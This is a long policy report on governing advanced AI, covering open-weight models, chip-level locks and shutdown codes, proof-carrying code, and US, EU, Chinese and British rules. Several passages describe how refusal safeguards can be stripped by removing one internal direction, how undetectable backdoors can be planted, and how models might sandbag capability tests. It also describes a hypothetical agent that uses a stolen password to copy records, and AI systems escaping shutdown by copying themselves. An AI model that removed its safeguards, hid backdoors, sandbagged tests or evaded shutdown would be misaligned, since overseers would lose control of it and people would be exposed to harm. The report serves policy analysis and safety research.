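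AI is easier to control than malware in one respect, because malware runs on any laptop while training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips. By Meta's count, training the largest Llama 3.1 model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so the training would take about 110 days on 10,000 chips. It is hard to buy and power that many chips without being noticed.

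Running the finished model takes far less hardware than training it. If each parameter takes up one byte, the model occupies 405 gigabytes, which fits in the 640 gigabytes of memory on a single server with eight H100s. Authorities might notice someone intent on breaking the rule if he trained his own model, but if he downloaded one, he could run it on a server rented by the hour.

### Models that nobody can recall

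A carmaker can recall a car because it has a record of the buyer and the owner wants the fault repaired. The developer of an open-weight model has neither advantage and cannot reach the copies on other people's machines. Even a limited release can leak. Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the files on a file-sharing network.

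Whoever has the parameters can also remove the safeguards. Andy Arditi and colleagues showed how little work this takes in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They averaged a model's internal numbers as it processed harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and took the difference, which is a direction in the space of the model's internal states. They altered the parameters so that the model could no longer represent anything along that direction. It largely stopped refusing harmful requests and lost little of its other ability. The method worked on all 13 chat models they tried, without any retraining.

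Developers can make a model harder to misuse by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered out texts on dangerous biology, and their model still had little knowledge of the subject after adversarial retraining on up to 300 million tokens of such texts. But the model could use the information if someone put it in the prompt. Filtering also works better for specialised facts than for general skills such as programming, which hackers need.

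*Beyond the binary*, a paper from the Centre for Future Generations, argues that open-weight models are rapidly catching up with closed ones. The best closed model in September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58 on an index that the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests. The Chinese company Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its own MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which it presented as the leading open-weight model. These scores don't show how many months separate the two, but in October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed by about three months on average. Russell told ERR in November 2026 that within a year open-weight models may be so capable that publishing them would be like handing weapons to billions of people.

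### Machines that check before they run

In his Senate testimony, Russell called policing the spread of software "essentially impossible" and proposed controlling the computers instead. Today's type-A machines run any program not identified as malicious. Antivirus software mainly compares files with known threats, so new malware can get through. Russell would replace these machines with type-B machines, which run only programs known to be safe and so would block a program of unknown origin by default.

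Russell thinks this may be feasible because very few companies can make the most advanced chips, in factories costing tens of billions of dollars. A government could require those companies to build the check into the hardware. He admits that the change would be "a huge lift", but software companies could speed it up by releasing new versions that work only on type-B machines.

The simplest check is a cryptographic signature, which shows who approved the software. In a toy version, everybody knows the numbers 33 and 3, but only the authorised producer knows 7. The producer reduces its program to a short code, or hash, in this case 4. It raises 4 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. This is the signature, and it accompanies the program.

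The machine computes the program's hash itself and gets 4. It then raises the signature, 16, to the power of 3 and divides by 33, which also leaves a remainder of 4. The two results match, so the program runs. If somebody strips out the safeguards, the hash might change to 5. The old signature would still give 4, so the machine would not run the program. An attacker could work out the secret number, 7, by noticing that 33 is 3 × 11, but real keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody knows how to factorise in a reasonable time.

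Phones provide some evidence that this works. An iPhone normally runs only software that Apple has approved, and iPhones have had far less malware than ordinary computers. But a signature on software proves only that someone with the key signed it. In 2020 spies inserted malicious code into an update from the American company SolarWinds, which signed it and sent it to about 18,000 customers. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, was signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies.

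AI adds a difficulty, because a model is mostly a file of numbers. A machine that checked only programs would let an approved mathematics program load an unapproved model. The machine therefore has to check data as well, and distinguish a language model from the tables of numbers in a weather forecast.

### Proof-carrying code

Signatures also require a licensing authority to decide whose software deserves one. Russell would rather avoid such authorities, which he calls "cumbersome and potentially restrictive". He prefers an idea that the computer scientist George Necula published in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). The software arrives with a proof that it obeys a stated rule, and the machine checks the proof before running it, so running the software doesn't require trusting its producer.

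Suppose the rule is that a program must never read outside its own table of 100 entries, numbered 0 to 99. The program adds up the entries. It starts with i = 0 and, as long as i is less than 100, it adds entry i to the total and increases i by 1. The proof has three steps:

1. At the start i is 0, so it is not negative.
2. If i is not negative, then i + 1 is not negative either.
3. The program reads an entry only when i is less than 100, so i is always a whole number from 0 to 99 when it reads.

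The machine works out from the code what needs proving, then checks each step of the proof. If an attacker changes the limit from 100 to 200, the machine will need a proof that every whole number from 0 to 199 is at most 99. This is false, so no valid proof exists and the program never runs. Finding a proof can be difficult, but checking one is quick, just as checking a sudoku solution is easier than finding one. Necula and his colleague Peter Lee used the method on packet filters, small programs that select which network messages to pass on.

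Linux runs a related check on small programs that users load into its core, but it analyses the program instead of requiring a proof. The checker rejects anything it cannot show to be safe, including some harmless programs. Security researchers have found several errors in it that let attackers through, so a type-B machine would be only as reliable as its own checker.

The three-step proof could easily be adapted to a large language model. To run the model, a computer multiplies and adds numbers from tables of known size, and an engineer can prove that it never reads outside those tables. But the proof would be useless, because it would be equally valid for a model that helps a poisoner and one that refuses.

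A useful proof would have to show that the model's answers are harmless, but nobody can define "harmless" exactly, since the same email can be marketing or fraud. Proving that a model follows even a precise rule, such as never printing a particular recipe, would be infeasible. The summing program does the same thing at every entry, so a proof can cover them all in three steps. Nobody has found a comparable regularity in a language model's parameters, so a proof may have to consider a vast number of separate cases. In the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified, each artificial neuron either passes on a signal or blocks it. With 300 neurons there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Their method could skip most of these, but a large language model has millions of neurons.

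A dishonest developer could also hide a backdoor from inspectors. Russell's testimony cites Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), who showed that the person training a network can plant a backdoor that makes specially prepared inputs produce any output that person chooses. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can detect it in any practical amount of time, so an inspection that finds nothing wrong is little evidence that the model has no backdoor.

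For now, a type-B machine could therefore require nothing more than a signature for an AI model, and somebody would have to run the licensing authority Russell hoped to avoid.

### Locks built into chips

In the November interview, Russell called for a cryptographic shutdown code as well as a lock in the chip that nobody can remove. He wanted the code because nobody can stop a clever AI system by unplugging it. The system must be unable to crack the code, disable it or escape it by copying itself.

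Dr. Evil can evade a shutdown message by disconnecting the machine from the network before the message arrives. A safer chip would need a newly signed permission every day, for example, and would stop when the last one expired. Disconnecting the machine would then shut it down too. A copy of the system would stop only if it was running on another chip with the same lock. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends work on a similar measure, offline licensing, without waiting for more ambitious hardware.

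The more ambitious hardware is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues describe in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), written for the British research agency ARIA. In this design, an AI chip sits in a sealed case with a second, smaller processor that monitors everything going in and out. If somebody tries to open the case, the device erases its secret keys, and it could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The smaller processor can be set to report on the chip's work or to block work that breaks a rule. It might also require a software update every three months and stop the chip if none arrives.

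Such devices could confirm roughly where a chip is, or how much computing went into a model. To measure computing, each device would sign a count of its own operations, and the devices would combine their counts. A company could then prove that it had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations without revealing the exact number. The devices could also stop a training run when the model exceeded a set score on a test of dangerous abilities, though developers might train models to do badly on the test.

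The most useful feature against Dr. Evil is encryption. The devices could encrypt a model's parameters so that the model ran only on approved chips with its safeguards intact. A developer could then let customers run the model on their own premises without giving them a file they could alter. But the processor cannot detect a user's intent. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for security holes, which looks the same on the chip whether the user wants to repair or exploit them.

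The *Global Regime* paper called flexHEGs "conceptual" in June 2025, and Petrie and colleagues expected that strong physical security and good verification methods could take several years to develop. Some components already exist, such as the chips Nvidia sells that encrypt their work and can confirm what software they are running. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also considers cheaper options, such as adding hardware to existing chips, changing their built-in software, or using the card that connects a server to its network for monitoring.

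The US Congress has so far asked for much less. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that a House committee passed the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March, in a version that did not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown. By early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the bill would now require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to install software that can locate its chips. None of these measures would show what a chip is computing.

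### Getting around the lock

A lock on new chips would not restrict the millions of AI chips that companies have already bought without one. A model like the largest Llama 3.1 can be trained in a few months on 10,000 H100s. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose that an international body register the existing chips, but they expect that criminals would still have access to small amounts of unregistered computing power. The problem should shrink over a period of years as old chips wear out.

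Training a model to a given level of performance also takes less computing over time. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the amount needed halves about every eight months. If that continued, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 440 in three years. The locks would still cover the most advanced models of the day, which take the most computing. That is enough if only the most advanced models are dangerous, but not if any model past a fixed level of skill at designing pathogens is dangerous.

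Chips are also easier to smuggle than their scarcity suggests. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China in violation of US export rules. Petrie and colleagues concede that a country able to make its own chips could leave an agreement by producing them without the lock. Rival manufacturers would also have a commercial reason to sell unlocked chips, since some buyers would pay extra for a chip that nobody else can monitor or stop.

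Attackers may also defeat the lock itself. In 2018 hackers published a flaw in the permanent start-up code of the Nvidia chip inside Nintendo's Switch games console, which let owners run unapproved software. Nintendo could fix the flaw only in new consoles, and mistakes in other permanent locks may be equally impossible to repair. In October 2025 researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They read the data passing between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted keys that let them fake the confirmation of what software the server was running. FlexHEGs would be better protected against this attack because the memory would be inside the sealed case.

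Sabotage at the factory is harder to rule out. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors thoroughly test one in every 1,000 finished devices. If a saboteur slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of catching at least one. But they note that one compromised device may be enough to steal a powerful model, and inspectors would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of testing it. They therefore also propose cameras, secure packaging and random allocation, so that the saboteur cannot predict which customer will receive the device. Anyone who did steal a model could copy it as easily as an open-weight one.

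Finally, whoever signs the software gains power over everyone who uses the machines. In 2019 Apple removed an app that protesters in Hong Kong used to track police, after criticism from Chinese state media. An authority that signed AI software could similarly refuse to sign software from a rival company or a critical newspaper. It could even stop whole data centres, including any that a hospital relied on, by withholding the three-monthly update.

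Petrie and colleagues acknowledge a "significant potential for abuse" and would reduce it by requiring several major states to approve every rule. This prevents one government from using the locks for its own purposes, but it also lets one government block an urgent rule. Alternatively, the devices could only report on the chips' work, which would give governments no new power to stop anyone, including Dr. Evil.

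### The case for open models

Advocates of open models object to giving a few companies and governments this much control. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records to a technology company, and the developer can't withdraw the model or raise its price. Arditi and colleagues needed the model's parameters to find the direction that controls refusal, so open models help safety research as well as people who want to remove safeguards.

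Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that critics should measure marginal risk, the harm an open model adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. They reviewed research on several kinds of misuse and found that most studies had not made this comparison. The argument is sound, but its conclusion can change as models improve. A talk to open-source developers, *the open weight dilemma*, accepts that AI is sharply lowering the skill needed for sophisticated hacking, but warns that rules such as the EU's AI Act could "accidentally kill open source".

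The commentator thezvi argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can both let anyone publish any model they like and deal with catastrophic risks. This is too strong if it means that nothing else would reduce the risks, since a law could still protect likely targets. But it is right about the models themselves, because a government with no power to prevent a release has to rely on other defences once the model is out.

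### Resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor would make those other defences the main policy. They distinguish non-proliferation, which limits who can obtain powerful AI, from resilience, which prepares society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They expect non-proliferation to fail because knowledge spreads and training gets cheaper, so governments would need ever harsher measures to maintain it. They also think it could add to the danger, because if everyone depended on a few approved models, a single flaw could affect everyone at once.

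Resilience includes finding and fixing software flaws before criminals exploit them, reporting incidents, and protecting the physical steps that an attack needs. Russell's own testimony describes an experiment with students at MIT in which chatbots took an hour to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and name companies unlikely to screen orders for synthetic DNA. A law requiring all suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders, for example, would obstruct an attacker whichever model he used. It would also work against somebody who had stripped the safeguards from an open model, which no rule for developers can do.

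Defences can be much slower than attacks, however, especially in biology. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine eleven months later, which was exceptionally fast. Relying on resilience also means assuming that society will survive the first failure and can learn from it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this assumption is reasonable because they expect AI to spread gradually and do not expect a system that suddenly outmatches every defender. Russell thinks such a system is possible, and resilience would offer little protection against it. So they disagree mainly about how powerful AI will become and how quickly.

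For less extreme dangers, restrictions and resilience can support each other. Suppose a closed model can find serious flaws in hospital software, and open models can do the same six months later. If the developer lets software companies use its model first, they have six months to find and fix the flaws. Hospitals then have to install the fixes. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that the WannaCry malware later exploited, but the attack two months later still disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England.

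## Where do the major jurisdictions agree and differ?

Restricting AI developers depends much more on other governments than repairing the software in a country's own hospitals does, because a company can train a model in one place and offer it everywhere over the internet. In early December 2026, the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom had very different rules for developers, but none forbade the fixed-objective designs that worry Russell.

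| Jurisdiction | What is forbidden? | Who must show safety? | Who can stop a deployment? | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Listed uses, such as social scoring | Developers, usually by assessing themselves | The AI Office and national authorities | Excluded if the system is purely military |
| US federal government | A few uses, such as publishing sexual deepfakes | Makers of some products, such as medical devices | Regulators of those products | Left to defence policy |
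| California and New York | Breaking or misrepresenting a company's own safety framework | Large developers, by publishing their own assessments | No agency, though a court might | California exempts lawful federal activity |
| China | Listed content, such as calls to overthrow the state | Providers of public services, before launch | The Cyberspace Administration | Outside the rules for public services |
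| UK | A few uses, such as making sexual deepfakes | Makers of some products, such as self-driving cars | Regulators of those products | Left to defence policy |

The major jurisdictions agree most clearly on sexual imagery. The EU has a new ban on AI-generated intimate imagery. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish such images of people without their consent. Britain has made it a crime to create them, and China bans all obscene content. Each government could extend laws it already had, but none had an older law about machines that resist being switched off.

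The EU places the broadest duties on developers of advanced models, but the developers run the tests themselves. The code of practice that describes the work in detail binds only the companies that signed it. Schwab and colleagues point out that following the code does not give a company the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would, and no such standard exists yet for general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU.

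### American states and the White House

President Trump's administration opposes binding limits on AI developers, and Congress has passed no general law on AI safety. States have legislated instead. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mainly applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each company must publish and follow a safety framework, and must publish a summary of its risk assessment whenever it releases a new model. It must also regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, so the law covers some unreleased systems. It must report a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

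A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the company writes the framework, and the law doesn't let officials stop a release.

The legislatures of California and New York both passed bills that would have forbidden unsafe deployment in general terms, but their governors stopped the bans. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models fully, and would have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out large models regardless of how people used them. A committee of the California Assembly called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor". New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar ban on unreasonably risky releases. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December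 on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law, and these amendments removed the ban. From January 2027, developers will have to report incidents to New York within 72 hours.

The White House wants fewer state AI laws. Congress can override state law (pre-emption), but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. The administration has since tried to limit these laws without Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal regulation already overrides conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase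 State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center contests each of these steps because none is an act of Congress.

The legal argument looks weak, but states have backed down without losing in court. In May, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a law based on giving people notice, before any judge had ruled on lawsuits from the company xAI and the Justice Department. The lawsuits were not the only pressure, since Colorado had already postponed the original Act in 2025. In Utah, a bill much like SB 53 cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then told the state Senate's Republican leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

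Technology companies argue that fifty sets of rules would be expensive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate that the federal government would gain about $600 billion from pre-emption through 2035. Nearly all of it is extra tax revenue that the trade group expects from faster adoption of AI, so the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. That many laws are a real burden for a small company selling, say, recruitment software in every state. But this burden is a poor argument against laws like SB 53, because California, Illinois and the failed Utah bill all used the same thresholds for computing and revenue, and a company large enough to meet them can handle three similar laws.

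A better argument for federal rules is that a catastrophe would not stay in one state. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that governors of both parties agreed in November that the federal government should oversee risks of national and international scope. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, makes a similar point in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), but he wants states to be free to act until Congress does. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said of a proposal to block state rules for that long. The proposal comes from a June House draft, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

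### What the new Congress could change

The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers, as Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). The version introduced in July would also have barred states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, which account for most of SB 53 and the measures modeled on it.

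Then Democrats won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their margins at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 or more in the Senate. Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, is rewriting it to set a minimum that states can exceed. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 15 days, New York's 72-hour deadline would survive, but another state's 30-day deadline would not. Some comparisons would be harder. If a state required reports within 72 hours but only when somebody died, and the federal law allowed 15 days but also covered break-ins, a court would have to decide which was more protective. Trahan also wants to require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the changes.

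Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Trump responded to the results by promising vetoes (Associated Press' *Democrats win the US House and Senate*). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives at full attendance. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Trump would also have less reason to sign a bill that sets a federal floor states could exceed, because his administration has wanted Congress to override state laws.

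Wiblin, who favours strict rules, therefore expects more from other routes. Both parties might support protection for whistleblowers or a requirement to secure models against theft, and negotiators can attach such measures to the annual defence bill, which a president can hardly veto. The Senate can also reject nominees for AI-related government posts. He doubts that these routes will be enough, and guesses that it would take another shock on the scale of the Hugging Face attack to produce a majority large enough to override a veto.

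### China tests before launch

Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services that can influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before opening to the public in the mainland. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. Officials can test a service first and keep it off the market if they are not satisfied. This procedure is closer to what Russell wants than any in Europe or America.

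China's national standard GB/T 45654, in force since November 2025, describes what providers should check. It is formally voluntary, but it was developed from a 2024 technical document that officials already used to review applications. That document requires a provider to draw at least 1,000 questions at random from a larger test bank, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample of harmless ones.

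China therefore sets numerical pass marks, whereas the EU's draft standard on risk management leaves companies to set their own. But China's tests mostly concern what a chatbot writes. The document lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct and infringements of other people's rights. It tells providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people or copy itself, but sets no test for either. The rules also do not cover a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public, so they would not apply to an attack from inside a laboratory.

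The rules on human-like services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, come closer to regulating design. They cover products such as AI companions that imitate a personality and form an emotional relationship with the user. The regulator's December 2025 draft barred providers from making it a design goal to replace human company, control users' psychology or induce dependence. It also required them to show users a reminder after two hours of continuous use and to have a person take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide. Services with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users would need a security assessment. An inspector could easily check the two-hour reminder, but a company's design goal would be much harder to prove, although internal memos about keeping users online might be enough.

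### Britain tests but cannot forbid

Britain has no general AI law. Existing regulators police AI in their own fields, but a general-purpose model belongs to no particular field until somebody puts it to use. Some regulators have strong powers. A medical regulator can take an unsafe diagnostic program off the market. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government will authorise self-driving cars against principles that aim for them to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

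For such models Britain relies on its AI Security Institute, which has no statutory mandate and tests only the models that companies choose to submit. A minister who received an alarming report from the institute would have to ask the developer to stop, or find an older law that applied. The EU has the power to withdraw a model but few people able to judge one, so it has begun to buy in help, including through a contract with METR on assessing the risk of losing control.

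### Twenty middle powers

Most countries have no frontier AI developer and must govern models built elsewhere. The August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues covers twenty such jurisdictions, including Kenya, Japan, Britain and the EU. In June and July, five researchers searched official legal texts for rules aimed at general-purpose AI in four areas: risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and their monitoring, and incident reporting. They coded each provision separately and recorded a gap only after completing a search. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

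The researchers found 101 relevant laws, guidelines, strategies and bills across twenty jurisdictions. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22 per cent of all provisions were in binding law. Six of the 136 provisions on testing were binding, and only two of those, one in the EU and one in South Korea, imposed a testing duty on the company that built the model. Half of the jurisdictions had no requirement of their own to report serious incidents. Eleven jurisdictions have a government body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds.

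Schwab and colleagues then asked whether these rules could be a basis for an international agreement on red lines, and concluded that they largely could not. Campaigners mostly want to prohibit dangerous capabilities, but only 24 of the 127 prohibitions in the study concern a capability, while 90 concern a use and 13 a harmful outcome. One deals with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none with offensive hacking. No prohibition specifies the level of capability at which it begins to apply. More than half do not specify who should detect a breach. Absolute bans omit this more often than conditional ones, because they tend to appear in criminal codes and ethics charters that nobody monitors continuously.

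Several governments have written different rules to address the same concern. Ethics guidelines in the United Arab Emirates say that AI should not hurt or deceive people autonomously. New South Wales asks its agencies about limits on self-replication and a working off switch, while India's guidelines call for human approval of critical autonomous actions. The purchasing agent could satisfy the Emirati principle but fail the New South Wales check because of the program it left running overnight. Whether it met India's guidelines would depend on whether a €20,000 payment counts as "critical".

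These counts describe texts rather than practice. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so counting only binding laws makes Japan look laxer than it is. The sample is unrepresentative and leaves out defence, and the categories come partly from EU law, which helps the EU score well. One of the five authors belongs to The Future Society, which helps to lead the campaign for red lines and so has an interest in the comparison. But the preference for regulating use is too large for these flaws to explain, and it makes sense for a country such as Kenya, which can fine a bank for misusing a model far more easily than it can inspect a training run in California.

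### One model, three countries

Suppose a Californian company trains the model behind the purchasing agent, a British data centre runs it, and a German wholesaler buys the agent. Training took 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is enough for the EU to presume systemic risk but too few for the model to count as a frontier model in California. Britain has no such category, and in China the rules would depend on whether the service was open to the public.

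Now the agent uses a stolen password to copy thousands of customer records from a supplier in Spain. If the breach is serious enough, the developer must report it to the AI Office, which could order the model off the European market. California would not require a report, even if the model were larger, because nobody was hurt. British police could investigate computer misuse, but that offence requires a person who knew the access was unauthorised. None of these authorities could order the British data centre to stop running the model for customers in Brazil.

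None of these governments accepts another's certificates for AI. The EU has mutual recognition agreements with several countries, under which each side accepts the other's inspections of products such as telecommunications equipment. The AI Act allows for similar agreements, but they only work when both sides' certificates mean roughly the same thing. A German authority would learn little about a system's accuracy from an American audit showing that the company followed its own framework. Recognition can also break down when one side changes its rules. The EU did not update its agreement with Switzerland when its new rules on medical devices took effect in May 2021, so Swiss manufacturers immediately needed a representative inside the EU to sell there.

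SB 53 contains a more modest version that other governments could copy. If California's emergency office finds that a federal incident-reporting rule is equivalent to the state's or stricter, a developer can comply with that rule instead. This needs no treaty, and because it covers only one duty, officials have to compare two reporting rules rather than two legal systems.

### Lenient places and absent companies

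Developers can also choose which jurisdiction to work in. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of 16 Uber self-driving cars because the company refused to apply for a testing permit. Uber then moved the cars to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. In March 2018 an Uber test car there killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road.

How easily a company can do this depends on where a rule applies. A rule on what people may buy applies wherever the product is sold, even if the seller is based elsewhere. In 2023 the US Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all of them, and the EU applies the AI Act to any company that sells in Europe. A rule on training or testing applies where the laboratory is, and a laboratory can move, though its engineers may not want to.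 The containment rules that might have prevented the Hugging Face attack are rules on training or testing, so they most need agreement between governments.

A law is also easier to apply to a foreign company than to enforce against it. Clearview AI, an American firm, built a facial recognition database from billions of photographs copied from the internet. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it a total of €90.5 million between 2022 and 2024. Clearview had no office or assets in the EU, and France fined it again for ignoring the first order. Enforcement is easier against the large AI developers because they have European customers and offices. Someone who publishes an open-weight model from outside the EU may have neither.

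### Trade rules and security exemptions

A government that insists on its own safety tests may face a complaint that it is protecting its own industry. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have agreed that technical rules for goods must not restrict trade more than necessary for a legitimate aim, such as safety, and should build on international standards where suitable ones exist. In 2002 the EU lost a case to Peru because its rule on which fish could be called sardines was not based on an international food standard. The Commission's refusal to accept ISO/IEC 42001 could draw the same complaint, but the Commission would have a good answer, since that standard defines risk differently from the AI Act. A model sold over the internet may also count as a service, to which looser rules apply.

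Rules on source code could be a bigger obstacle to certification. The 2020 trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars governments from demanding a foreign company's source code as a condition of sale, though a regulator may ask for it in a specific investigation or inspection. Nobody has settled whether a model's parameters count as source code. If they do, Canada could examine an American model after an accident but might have trouble requiring inspection of every such model before sale.

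Most military and security work falls outside all these laws. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for defence or national security, even if a private company runs them. SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. These civilian rules would therefore not stop an army in any of the four jurisdictions from commissioning the kind of long-term planning agent that Cohen and his co-authors want to ban. The exemptions have practical reasons, since armed forces will not submit weapons to a civilian notified body, but a planner that escaped from a military network would be no safer than one that escaped from OpenAI.

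### Do European rules spread?

The Columbia law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules become global ones. Companies want to sell in Europe, and if making two versions of a product costs more than making one strict version, they sell the strict one everywhere. After the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, many firms rebuilt their data systems for customers everywhere. If AI companies did the same, the differences between jurisdictions would matter much less.

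There is some evidence that the EU's rules influence those elsewhere. South Korea has enacted a law that, like the EU's, uses a computing threshold in setting duties for AI developers, and a Chilean expert described his government's bill as closely modelled on the AI Act. Schwab and colleagues also cite an argument that the EU's code would become the global baseline for the companies that signed it, because its safety measures apply to the model itself, which would make it too expensive to customise models for each market.

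So far, the evidence against the AI Act's rules spreading beyond the EU is stronger than the evidence for it. Chile's bill has been before the legislature since 2024, and universities, companies and campaigners all opposed it at public hearings. Similar bills in Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria have not passed either. Apart from Korea, countries that borrowed from the Act took its high-risk category but left out its duties for general-purpose models, which are the part most relevant to loss of control. The EU itself has postponed its high-risk duties. Much of what the Act requires is documentation, so a company can sell the same model everywhere and write the documents only for the EU.

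Whether one jurisdiction's rule changes products elsewhere probably depends on which part of the product companies have to change. If European law required developers to filter dangerous biology out of the training data, they would be unlikely to train a second, unfiltered model for the rest of the world. But if it required a filter on the model's answers, they could switch it on for users in Paris and leave it off for users in Texas.

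The EU would find it harder to get developers to give up a whole design than to add a safeguard. Suppose a developer earns €40 billion a year, a fifth of it in the EU. It would rather accept a safeguard costing €2 billion worldwide than lose €8 billion in European sales. But if the EU banned a design that brought in €10 billion a year elsewhere, the company would do better to leave Europe and keep the design.

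## What made earlier norms against dangerous technologies hold or fail?

No single government can make developers everywhere give up a profitable design. But governments have agreed to give up other technologies, including poison gas and CFCs, and some of these agreements have worked much better than others.

### How a norm forms

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, trace norms to advocates who persuade others that an accepted practice is wrong. After seeing the wounded from the battle of Solferino in 1859, the Genevan businessman Henry Dunant helped found what became the Red Cross and campaigned for the first Geneva Convention. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war.

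If the advocates win over enough countries, the norm reaches a tipping point. Other governments then adopt it one after another, often without pressure at home, because they want to be seen as legitimate and to be respected. After the first American women's rights convention in 1848, it took until 1930 for twenty countries to give women the vote. About 48 more did in the next twenty years. Finally, people follow the norm out of habit and no longer debate it.

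Finnemore and Sikkink find that norms rarely reach a tipping point before a third of all states have adopted them. It also matters which states adopt the norm. A state is critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. A landlocked country, for example, is not critical to a norm against laying sea mines, because its promise not to lay them protects no ships.

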